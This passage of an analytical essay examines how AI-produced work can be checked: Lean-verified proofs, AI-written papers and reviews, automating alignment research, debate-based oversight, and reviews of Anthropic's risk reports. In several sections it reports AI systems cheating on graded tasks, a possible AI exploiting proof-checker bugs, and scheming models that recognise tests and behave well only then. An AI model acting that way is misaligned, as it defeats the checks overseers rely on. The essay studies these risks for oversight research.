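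The Lean code can also prove less than the paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. When OpenAI later refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, the Lean proof gave a slightly weaker bound than the paper, as Fortnow mentions in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

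How much a person has to read depends on the definitions in the statement, not on the length of the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has over 100,000 definitions that experts have vetted, and a statement that uses only those may take a few minutes to read. But the AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who says they have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

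Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a theorem that a list is complete. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. But a proof could still pass if a definition were too broad, because a list that includes too much can still be complete.

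Rushed work on these statements could do lasting harm. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize known mathematics but warn against doing it as quickly as possible. If thousands of later theorems relied on a definition nobody had read, a mistake in it would change the meaning of them all, and each would still pass the kernel.

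### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at five minutes each would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

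A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They went through four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

1. Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have tailored the statement to the proof.
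2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got identical results.
3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's and found them the same. A dishonest proof could also add the theorem to its axioms and then "prove" it in one step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing the axioms, which were Lean's three standard ones.
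4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that can't run as a program, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

One of the checkers, con-leche, checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in three minutes and 15 seconds on a 64-thread computer. Another took 28 minutes. Unlike in curl's case, producing the work took longer than checking it. According to Torres, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, while the check took minutes of computing and a day of volunteers' time. Large proofs do require powerful computers. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes.

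The fourth question matters because kernels can have bugs, and past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) raises the worry that a sufficiently motivated AI could use a kernel bug to prove something false. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to, but agents cheat on programming tests often enough that this is worth guarding against.

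Running several checkers helps as long as they don't share the same bug. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Someone still has to trust set theory, the hardware, and whatever checked con-leche's proof, but an error would have to get past all of the checkers to matter.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more philosophical objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority, because a person who hasn't studied the proof doesn't personally know that the result is true. That is correct, but mathematicians already take most of what they believe on authority, and a proof checker is a better authority than a few busy colleagues. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy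 Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits giving up on fully understanding several landmark results and trusting the authors and other readers instead.

The record so far supports this. According to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate by November 20, while several results without one had been withdrawn. These included three papers from OpenAI's October release, all withdrawn because of a sign error. The three papers are under 1% of the roughly 400 in the release without Lean code, but that figure includes only errors that readers found in the first few weeks.

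### What a checked proof leaves to do

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Fortnow learned the difference between checking a proof and understanding it as a graduate student in 1985, after spending many hours checking every step of a difficult handwritten proof. When Fortnow began to present it, the supervisor asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow could not provide it.

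Until recently, a proof was good evidence that somebody understood something new, because a person could hardly prove a famous conjecture without having an idea that others could learn from. Written proposals on Freelancer.com were informative for much the same reason. A 17-million-line proof may contain such ideas too, but somebody has to find them. Aaronson expects this to take years for the Riemann hypothesis.

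In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe OpenAI's October release as pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticize, generalize and use it. This process depends on limited human attention, and DeMillo and Lipton argue that a flood of unread manuscripts will overwhelm it.

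Their argument is weakest on correctness, where a proof checker can filter the manuscripts without taking anyone's attention. It is stronger on understanding. If each of the 722 manuscripts took a specialist one week to absorb, the total would be about 15 years of work. Split among a thousand mathematicians, that is less than a week each, but only a handful of people have the background for some of the papers, and they may all be busy with the same few results. More releases of this size would add to the backlog.

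AI can also make proofs easier to understand. Fortnow notes that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI system for help, and that early versions of human proofs were often badly written too. After OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days, weakening the result somewhat to make the proof easier to follow. Aaronson describes another case, in which three computer scientists published a fast new algorithm for connecting the points of a network with the least total edge weight. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had carefully verified the argument and then simplified it.

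It isn't clear who will want to do that work if the credit goes to whoever solved the problem first. Bessis once announced a theorem on a conference slide, hoping a younger mathematician would write it up. Nobody did, and Bessis now thinks the announcement destroyed the incentive, because writing up someone else's result earns little recognition. AI companies could destroy the same incentive for hundreds of theorems at once.

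AI has also made it less clear whose names should be on a paper. OpenAI lists itself as the author, which Friedman calls highly unusual, and Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper credits only Claude. When a paper has no formal proof, a human author is useful because they have a reputation to lose if the paper is wrong.

Judging a theorem's significance has been easy so far because people agree that conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis are important long before anyone proves them. If AI systems start choosing their own questions, someone will have to judge whether each new theorem is worth anyone's time, which a proof checker cannot do.

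### Papers without a formal proof

No program can check a paper about an experiment the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a formal proof. Ma proposes judging such a paper on its novelty, its significance and its validity, meaning whether its evidence and reasoning support its claims. Experts can often form a first opinion of novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. Validity takes much more work to judge, because the reader has to follow long chains of reasoning through the methods and evidence. In formal mathematics, a computer can check validity in minutes, and people spend their time judging novelty and significance.

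According to Ma, papers are hard to check partly because they are written in prose. An author has to turn a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into a single sequence of sentences, and many of the connections get lost. In an invented example, the first page of a paper says that a tutoring app raises exam scores by 8%. Page 12 mentions that a third of the pupils stopped using the app, and a table in the appendix shows that the remaining ones had better grades to begin with. Each sentence is true, but the reader has to notice that the last two undermine the first. Every later reader has to notice this again, because nobody has recorded the connection.

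The waste can be large even if every reader is careful. Suppose eight readers each check five claims in the earlier report, which has 40 claims, two of them false. If they choose claims at random and independently, there is an 11% chance that all eight miss both errors. If they divide the claims among themselves, they check all 40 and can't miss either error. Dividing the claims takes the same total effort, but it requires a shared list and some trust in the other readers.

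Ma proposes that authors publish such a list, called a blueprint, alongside the paper. It is a diagram in which claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions and open questions are separate items joined by labeled links such as "supports" or "contradicts". A reviewer can attach a risk to a particular claim, and the author has to answer it or revise the claim. Software can flag simple faults, such as a claim marked as supported but linked to no evidence. The idea comes from a planning tool for Lean projects that splits a long proof into small parts for different people to work on.

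Suppose a blueprint takes the author 40 units of effort, in the units of the first section, and reduces each reader's check from 10 to 6. It then saves effort overall once more than ten people check the paper. Many papers never have that many such readers, and the author spends the 40 units either way. Ma acknowledges that earlier attempts at structured publishing stalled because they asked authors for extra work without a reward, but expects AI agents to take over much of that work. As Ma concedes, though, an AI system that can write a plausible paper can also write a plausible blueprint for it. Nor can a diagram reveal that somebody made up the data. Ma calls the benefit to reviewers a hypothesis that still needs testing.

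Better AI reviewers would be an alternative, but Ma doubts they will be enough, partly because in tests automated tools have missed most of the serious errors in manuscripts or judged poorly whether results can be reproduced. Some of that evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since. On the same day as Alpöge's proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was written by people without Lean. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Human referees would probably have needed months to read it.

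One success with a mathematical draft doesn't show that AI can review a drug trial or a survey of voters, because in mathematics everything a reviewer needs is on the page. An experimental result depends on events in a laboratory that the reviewer didn't see. Ma agrees that the only real check on some results is to repeat the work.

Ma's other reason for doubt is that paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and careless authors can keep using unreliable tools, however good the best ones become. This is a fair point about the supply of bad papers, but it doesn't follow that checking has to fall behind, because journals could use the best tools even if authors didn't.

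### Rules for authors and reviewers

Some of the volunteers who review papers for conferences and journals now hand the job to AI. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If each paper gets four reviews and the AI-written ones are spread at random, 61% of papers have at least one. An AI-written review isn't necessarily bad, but editors ask for several reviews to get independent opinions, and two reviewers who paste the same paper into the same model may provide only one. Editors also have to check the reviews as well as the papers, because a plausible review that nobody has thought about is as easy to produce as a plausible paper.

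Some AI-written papers can already get through review. The AI Scientist-v2 paper reported that one manuscript by its system, which does research and writes it up without human help, scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading AI conference. Workshops have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so this is a modest achievement by now, but it shows that reviewers' scores no longer guarantee that a person did the work.

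In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv began requiring proof of peer review before it posts computer science survey articles, which summarize existing research. It made the change because AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. Ma cites a commentary that compares the stream of AI-written surveys to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overloads a website with requests.

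The rule is easy for arXiv to apply, since a moderator only has to confirm that a journal or conference accepted the survey. The harder work of reading it is left to the reviewers there. If they are careful, this may be worthwhile, because a few people read each survey closely and thousands of arXiv's users are spared the bad ones. But the rule relies on acceptance as evidence of quality, and that evidence is weaker if a fifth of reviewers are passing on a model's opinion. The rule also delays good surveys, which matters in a field where a summary can be out of date within months.

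Many journals have also adopted policies on the use of AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu concluded in a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which Ma cites, that these policies had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing. That isn't surprising in terms of the inspection game, since the check is unreliable when an editor usually can't tell how an author wrote a paragraph, and the penalty for not disclosing AI use is small.

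But if the aim is a reliable literature, journals should measure serious errors rather than the amount of AI-assisted writing. A researcher who uses AI to polish the English in a sound paper adds to the surge He and Bu report without doing any harm, and a made-up result does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it. A better test would be to have specialists thoroughly check random samples of papers from before and after a journal changed its policy, then compare the share with serious errors. This would take a lot of specialists' time, as peer review does, but a few hundred papers would be enough to detect a large change.

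## Handing alignment research to AI systems

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and to tell whether they do. Researchers train models to be honest, build tests that try to provoke bad behavior, study the computations inside a model, and work out in theory how systems smarter than people might go wrong. Some of this work produces a number that a computer can check, but much of it produces an argument, such as "this model passed our tests, so it is safe to release".

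Several AI companies plan to have AI systems do most alignment research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, explains in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that this is because solving alignment might take a lot of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few.

### Leike's plan

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the plan in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike wrote that people only have to build an AI system that speeds up alignment research, rather than find a complete solution themselves. The system would produce most of the work and people would concentrate on evaluating it, which Leike called "a lot easier".

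In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

The plan depends on alignment research being easier to check than to produce. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discusses exceptions to the rule that checking is easier, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than unscrambling it without the key. He thinks what matters is whether the exceptions include the work people want done, and he claims that academic research, including alignment research, is not an exception.

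Leike also expects people to check the work with help from AI critics, which would point out flaws that a reviewer would otherwise miss. The claim then becomes that people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at coming up with them.

Checking research could be easier than producing it and still not be easy enough. Even if checking a paper takes a tenth as long as writing one, a hundredfold increase in papers would make checking them all ten times as much work as writing papers was before the increase.

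### Research that nobody can test in time

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth applies his argument from the dispute with Christiano, which was about checking in general, to alignment. The post opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert can't make the client see why this is impossible. An expert who wants to be paid might deliver something that looks right and hide the problems, and an honest one might misunderstand what the client wants without either of them noticing. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on outsourcing, and thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be very ignorant clients. But as people come to understand alignment better, they can check more of the research and so hand over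 more of it.

*Training AI to do alignment research* summarizes a related objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people train an AI on research they don't know how to do, it will learn to repeat their mistakes. Only having to grade the research, instead of writing it, may not help them much. In 2021 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, debated how abruptly AI would become more powerful, and readers were confused about which of them was right. People grading similar arguments from an AI system would be confused in the same way.

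In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith separates alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods, such as mathematical proof, from what he calls conceptual research. For example, an experiment can show whether a new training method makes a model lie less often on a certain test, but whether the test would catch a model that knows it is being tested is largely a conceptual question. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first kind of research, and proposes doing a huge amount of it to help automate the second. Overall, he thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely.

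One reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that it may always be easier to automate work that makes AI more capable than work that makes it safer. Capabilities researchers can ultimately measure their success by something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment researchers have only human judgment to go by and might not get a second try. Carlsmith's plan doesn't have to remove this difference, but it does need testable research to make conceptual research noticeably easier to judge, and nobody has shown that yet.

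The most detailed case against the plan is *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. It argues that the plan could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. In the paper's sketch of the plan, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the new generation, which then helps assess its successor.

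Nobody can safely test this estimate directly, because that would mean giving a model the chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it takes it. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real case. People are often bad at such judgments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which 19th-century physicists widely believed in without good evidence. Later experiments exposed the physicists' mistake, but alignment researchers could discover theirs by deploying a dangerous system.

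Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors of judgment to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training a model on human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, a model might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is a test. If a safety argument relies on ideas that people can't follow, they can't find its errors.

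Even a set of papers with no errors can mislead someone who combines their evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose scheming starts out at 50% likely, and each paper's test always clears an honest model and clears a scheming one half the time. If the ten tests are independent and all clear the model, the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every test clears every model, the probability falls only to about 9%, and a thousand more papers that rely on the same theory would leave it there.

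These worries rest on argument, because nobody has measured whether more errors survive review in AI-written alignment research than in human-written research. The first worry is more plausible given the experiments in which AI judges caught a smaller share of errors when a stronger model had written the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the rest by giving AI systems research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended, so that somebody already knows the answer.

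### Research with a score and research without one

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on an alignment research problem whose results a computer could grade. In the problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one, just as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The measure is the share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

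In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving on the best earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum, then recovered 97% after five more days. The models worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

On the example's scale, that is the difference between scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. The models also found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't foreseen. In a technical post, Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, meaning measures on which AI researchers can improve their scores without merely exploiting the measures' quirks. Whether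 a measure has that property is a conceptual question in Carlsmith's sense, so the experiment automated the work he expected to be easy and left people with more of the conceptual work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different research skill, the ability to choose which experiments to run. Models and human experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. They only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful chip for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

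The main measure compares the computing time a model and an expert need to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours when the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts'.

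Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to check. Scoring an attempt usually took under ten minutes, and models could see their progress as they worked. On four of the problems, they also tested the models with the scoring method hidden. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts they were compared with had still seen their scores. But both multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if the models depend on having a quick test.

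The models were also worse than the experts at checking their own findings. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could not tell a small improvement from luck. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 model submissions, and none contained a really new component, but none of the human submissions did either.

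When there is no score, human experts are the only available standard, and they often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals that Claude had written. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussing their disagreements in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the judgments they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal.

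This is a weak signal. Suppose one of the two proposals is always better and the researchers make their mistakes independently. By the formula used earlier to estimate judges' accuracy from their agreement, 53% agreement means that each researcher picks the better proposal about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means 80% of the time. If the researchers share misconceptions, their true accuracy could be lower.

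For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs whose scores were far apart. They estimate that researchers agree on such pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%, and most models weren't clearly better than chance. The margin of error is about ten points either way. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points for disagreeing with them. One of the benchmark's makers wrote on the forum LessWrong that it is unclear whether training a model to do well on one hard-to-check research benchmark would make it better at others. They added that models would probably be much stronger by now if that were easy.

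*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar weakness in four areas of AI research. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI systems with the papers people published in each area in 2026. The systems were fairly good at finding the directions researchers went on to pursue, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers chose. This comparison too measures how well the systems match researchers' choices, and the researchers' choice isn't always the best one.

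### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. In the simplest method, critique, one model produces a piece of work and another lists its flaws. A person checks each supposed flaw and then decides whether to accept the work. Training rewards the critic for flaws that the person confirms.

OpenAI tested this on computer code in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues found that people preferred a GPT-4-based model's critiques to human reviewers' critiques in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. Critics have become far better since then, as the maintainers of curl found. But people can usually demonstrate a bug,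 whereas an objection to a conceptual argument may only give the reader a second argument to evaluate.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds somebody to answer the critic. In its recursive form, two models, here called Alice and Bob, argue in front of a judge:

1. Alice gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims, which together imply the answer.
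2. Bob picks the claim that he considers false.
3. Alice breaks that claim into still smaller ones, and Bob picks again.
4. When a claim is small enough, the judge checks it directly. If it holds up, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If Alice splits each claim into ten and they do this five times, the full argument has 100,000 elementary claims, but the judge has to check only one. In the earlier 40-claim report, a reader who picked claims at random had to check half of them to be 80% sure. Debate leaves the judge much less to check because Bob, who is as capable as Alice and wants to win, does the searching.

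Debate had some early success with people as judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without any help. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. The models are now outdated, and the task suited debate because the debaters could settle many points by quoting the story. Models debating whether a safety test would work on a future system would have no such text to quote.

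Debate also fails if Bob can't find the false claim. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose Alice falsely says that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob has run a quick test showing the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of these claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. Bob can only guess which claim is false, and will probably pick a true one.

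The judge now can't tell Bob apart from a dishonest debater who objects at random to a correct argument. In this example, Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. In a dispute about AI safety, he might have good reason to think a conclusion is wrong but no comparable test to show the judge. This can happen even if Alice is honest, since a model can write a long argument with an undetected flaw.

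*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the rules. Alice, now the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims, but Bob, now the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Alice no longer gains an advantage from an argument whose flaw nobody can locate, because she can't show where Bob's estimates are wrong.

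The mathematical guarantee behind this is limited. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes it, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning often fail this condition. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be right, the conclusion is 90% likely when each step is 99.99% likely, but only 37% likely when each step is 99.9% likely. An honest Alice would have to convince the judge of a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point at each step, or find a more stable argument.

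Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which doubts that existing forms of debate can handle a whole safety assessment. Some of the smaller claims, such as claims about how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, will still need judgment, and experts may disagree about them. Breaking up the problem helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Putting the parts back together is the greater difficulty. In most debate methods the small claims logically imply the large one, but a safety assessment combines probabilities from sources that, like the ten papers, may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues propose developing methods that take such connections into account and testing them on problems that only experts can judge.

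### What it takes to check a safety claim

Companies are already handing research to AI systems without waiting for these methods. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers much more than alignment research and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

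METR examined Anthropic's progress with unusually broad access. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the check, and the people who saw the evidence were still unsure what it meant.

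A safety claim takes even more work to check than a claim about progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Its case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe consists of eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support it:

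- Earlier Anthropic models gave no reason to suspect one.
- Anthropic has experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment.
- The particular training that these models received probably didn't produce it.
- Tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

Anthropic takes each of these arguments to suggest "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes "very unlikely" overall. That is reasonable if the arguments are mostly independent. But if a model can recognize tests and behave well in them, both the first and last arguments become weaker. The report lists among its limitations that models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude could share the blind spots of the models being assessed.

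Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

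So the reviewers agreed with the conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. Something similar happened with Anthropic's claims about the risk of AI automating research. METR reviewed the company's February report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

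If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment, since that reason for confidence weakens as capabilities grow. Reviewers also depend on Anthropic for their evidence. In the costly-verification model, an agent could gain by making its claims harder to check. Anthropic may have good reasons for keeping secrets, but its decisions about what outsiders can see affect how much work a check takes and how much anyone can learn from it.

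## The claim that checking limits the whole economy

The cases so far each concern one field, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a claim about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect AI to do almost any work whose results can be measured, at close to the cost of the computing power. Growth would then depend on how much of that work people can check and take responsibility for. They argue that this limit is missing from most economic models, in which cheap AI output automatically has value.

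### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model gives every task in the economy two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

A task's difficulty, which Catalini and colleagues call information entropy, is roughly how many things one would have to measure to do it well. Knowledge includes public knowledge and firms' private data. The feedback delay is how long it takes to discover a mistake, which is milliseconds for a compilation error and years for a bad investment in a start-up. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often predict the outcome instead of waiting for it.

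Firms automate a task if automating it costs less than a person's wage, *w*. They can afford to check it if verifying it costs less than a budget, *B*, the most they are willing to pay for a check. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones. The zone names are from the paper, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
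| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Proving a theorem in Lean |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a company's ten-year strategy |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Fixing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Mentoring a young scientist |

An AI system can write a ten-year strategy in minutes, but the strategy's flaws may take years to appear. Anyone can see whether a repaired pipe leaks, though fixing it still takes a plumber.

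The share of the economy's tasks that are cheap to automate is *m*<sub>A</sub>, the share that people can afford to check is *m*<sub>H</sub>, and the share that meet both conditions is the verifiable share, *s*<sub>v</sub>. The "measurability gap", *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>H</sub>, is related to the cost gap, but it compares shares of tasks instead of the two costs of one task.

Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen, because computing power keeps getting cheaper while checking depends on human time and experience. They point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds.

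### Why checking might fall behind

Catalini and colleagues expect automation to reduce the supply of people who can check. Junior staff learn to recognize mistakes by doing routine work, and firms now have a reason to give that work to AI. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work or practice, and a fixed fraction *d* of it is lost each year. It therefore settles at

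(routine work + practice) / *d*.

If AI takes on half of the routine work and nothing replaces the lost training, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of checking doubles. If 5% of experience is lost each year, the first half of that decline takes about 14 years, so lost training can't explain a shortage of checkers today.

As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI replaced people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI assisted them. This supports the first step of the argument, that firms hire fewer juniors, but it doesn't show that the people they do hire become worse at checking or that experienced checkers are getting scarcer.

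The model is also inconsistent about experience. In one extension, Catalini and colleagues assume that wages rise more than proportionally with experience. Their formula then makes a less experienced checker cheaper, so losing experience would lower the cost of checking. Both assumptions could be right if one is about differences between experts and the other is about changes in the whole workforce over time, but the model uses the same symbol for both.

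They propose deliberate practice as a remedy, with AI simulating difficult cases for people to learn from. In an interview in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini advises juniors to build things with every AI tool they can get, find out what is wrong with what they built and try again. The paper notes that simulation has a limit, because AI could also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

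Experts also help to automate their own work, which the paper calls the codifier's curse. When a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the correction becomes training data for the next model. The lawyer gains little by refusing to provide it, because another lawyer with similar skills will sell the same corrections. But the effect on the gap is unclear, because records of past mistakes also help people and software find new ones. Catalini and colleagues recommend collecting such records to make checking cheaper.

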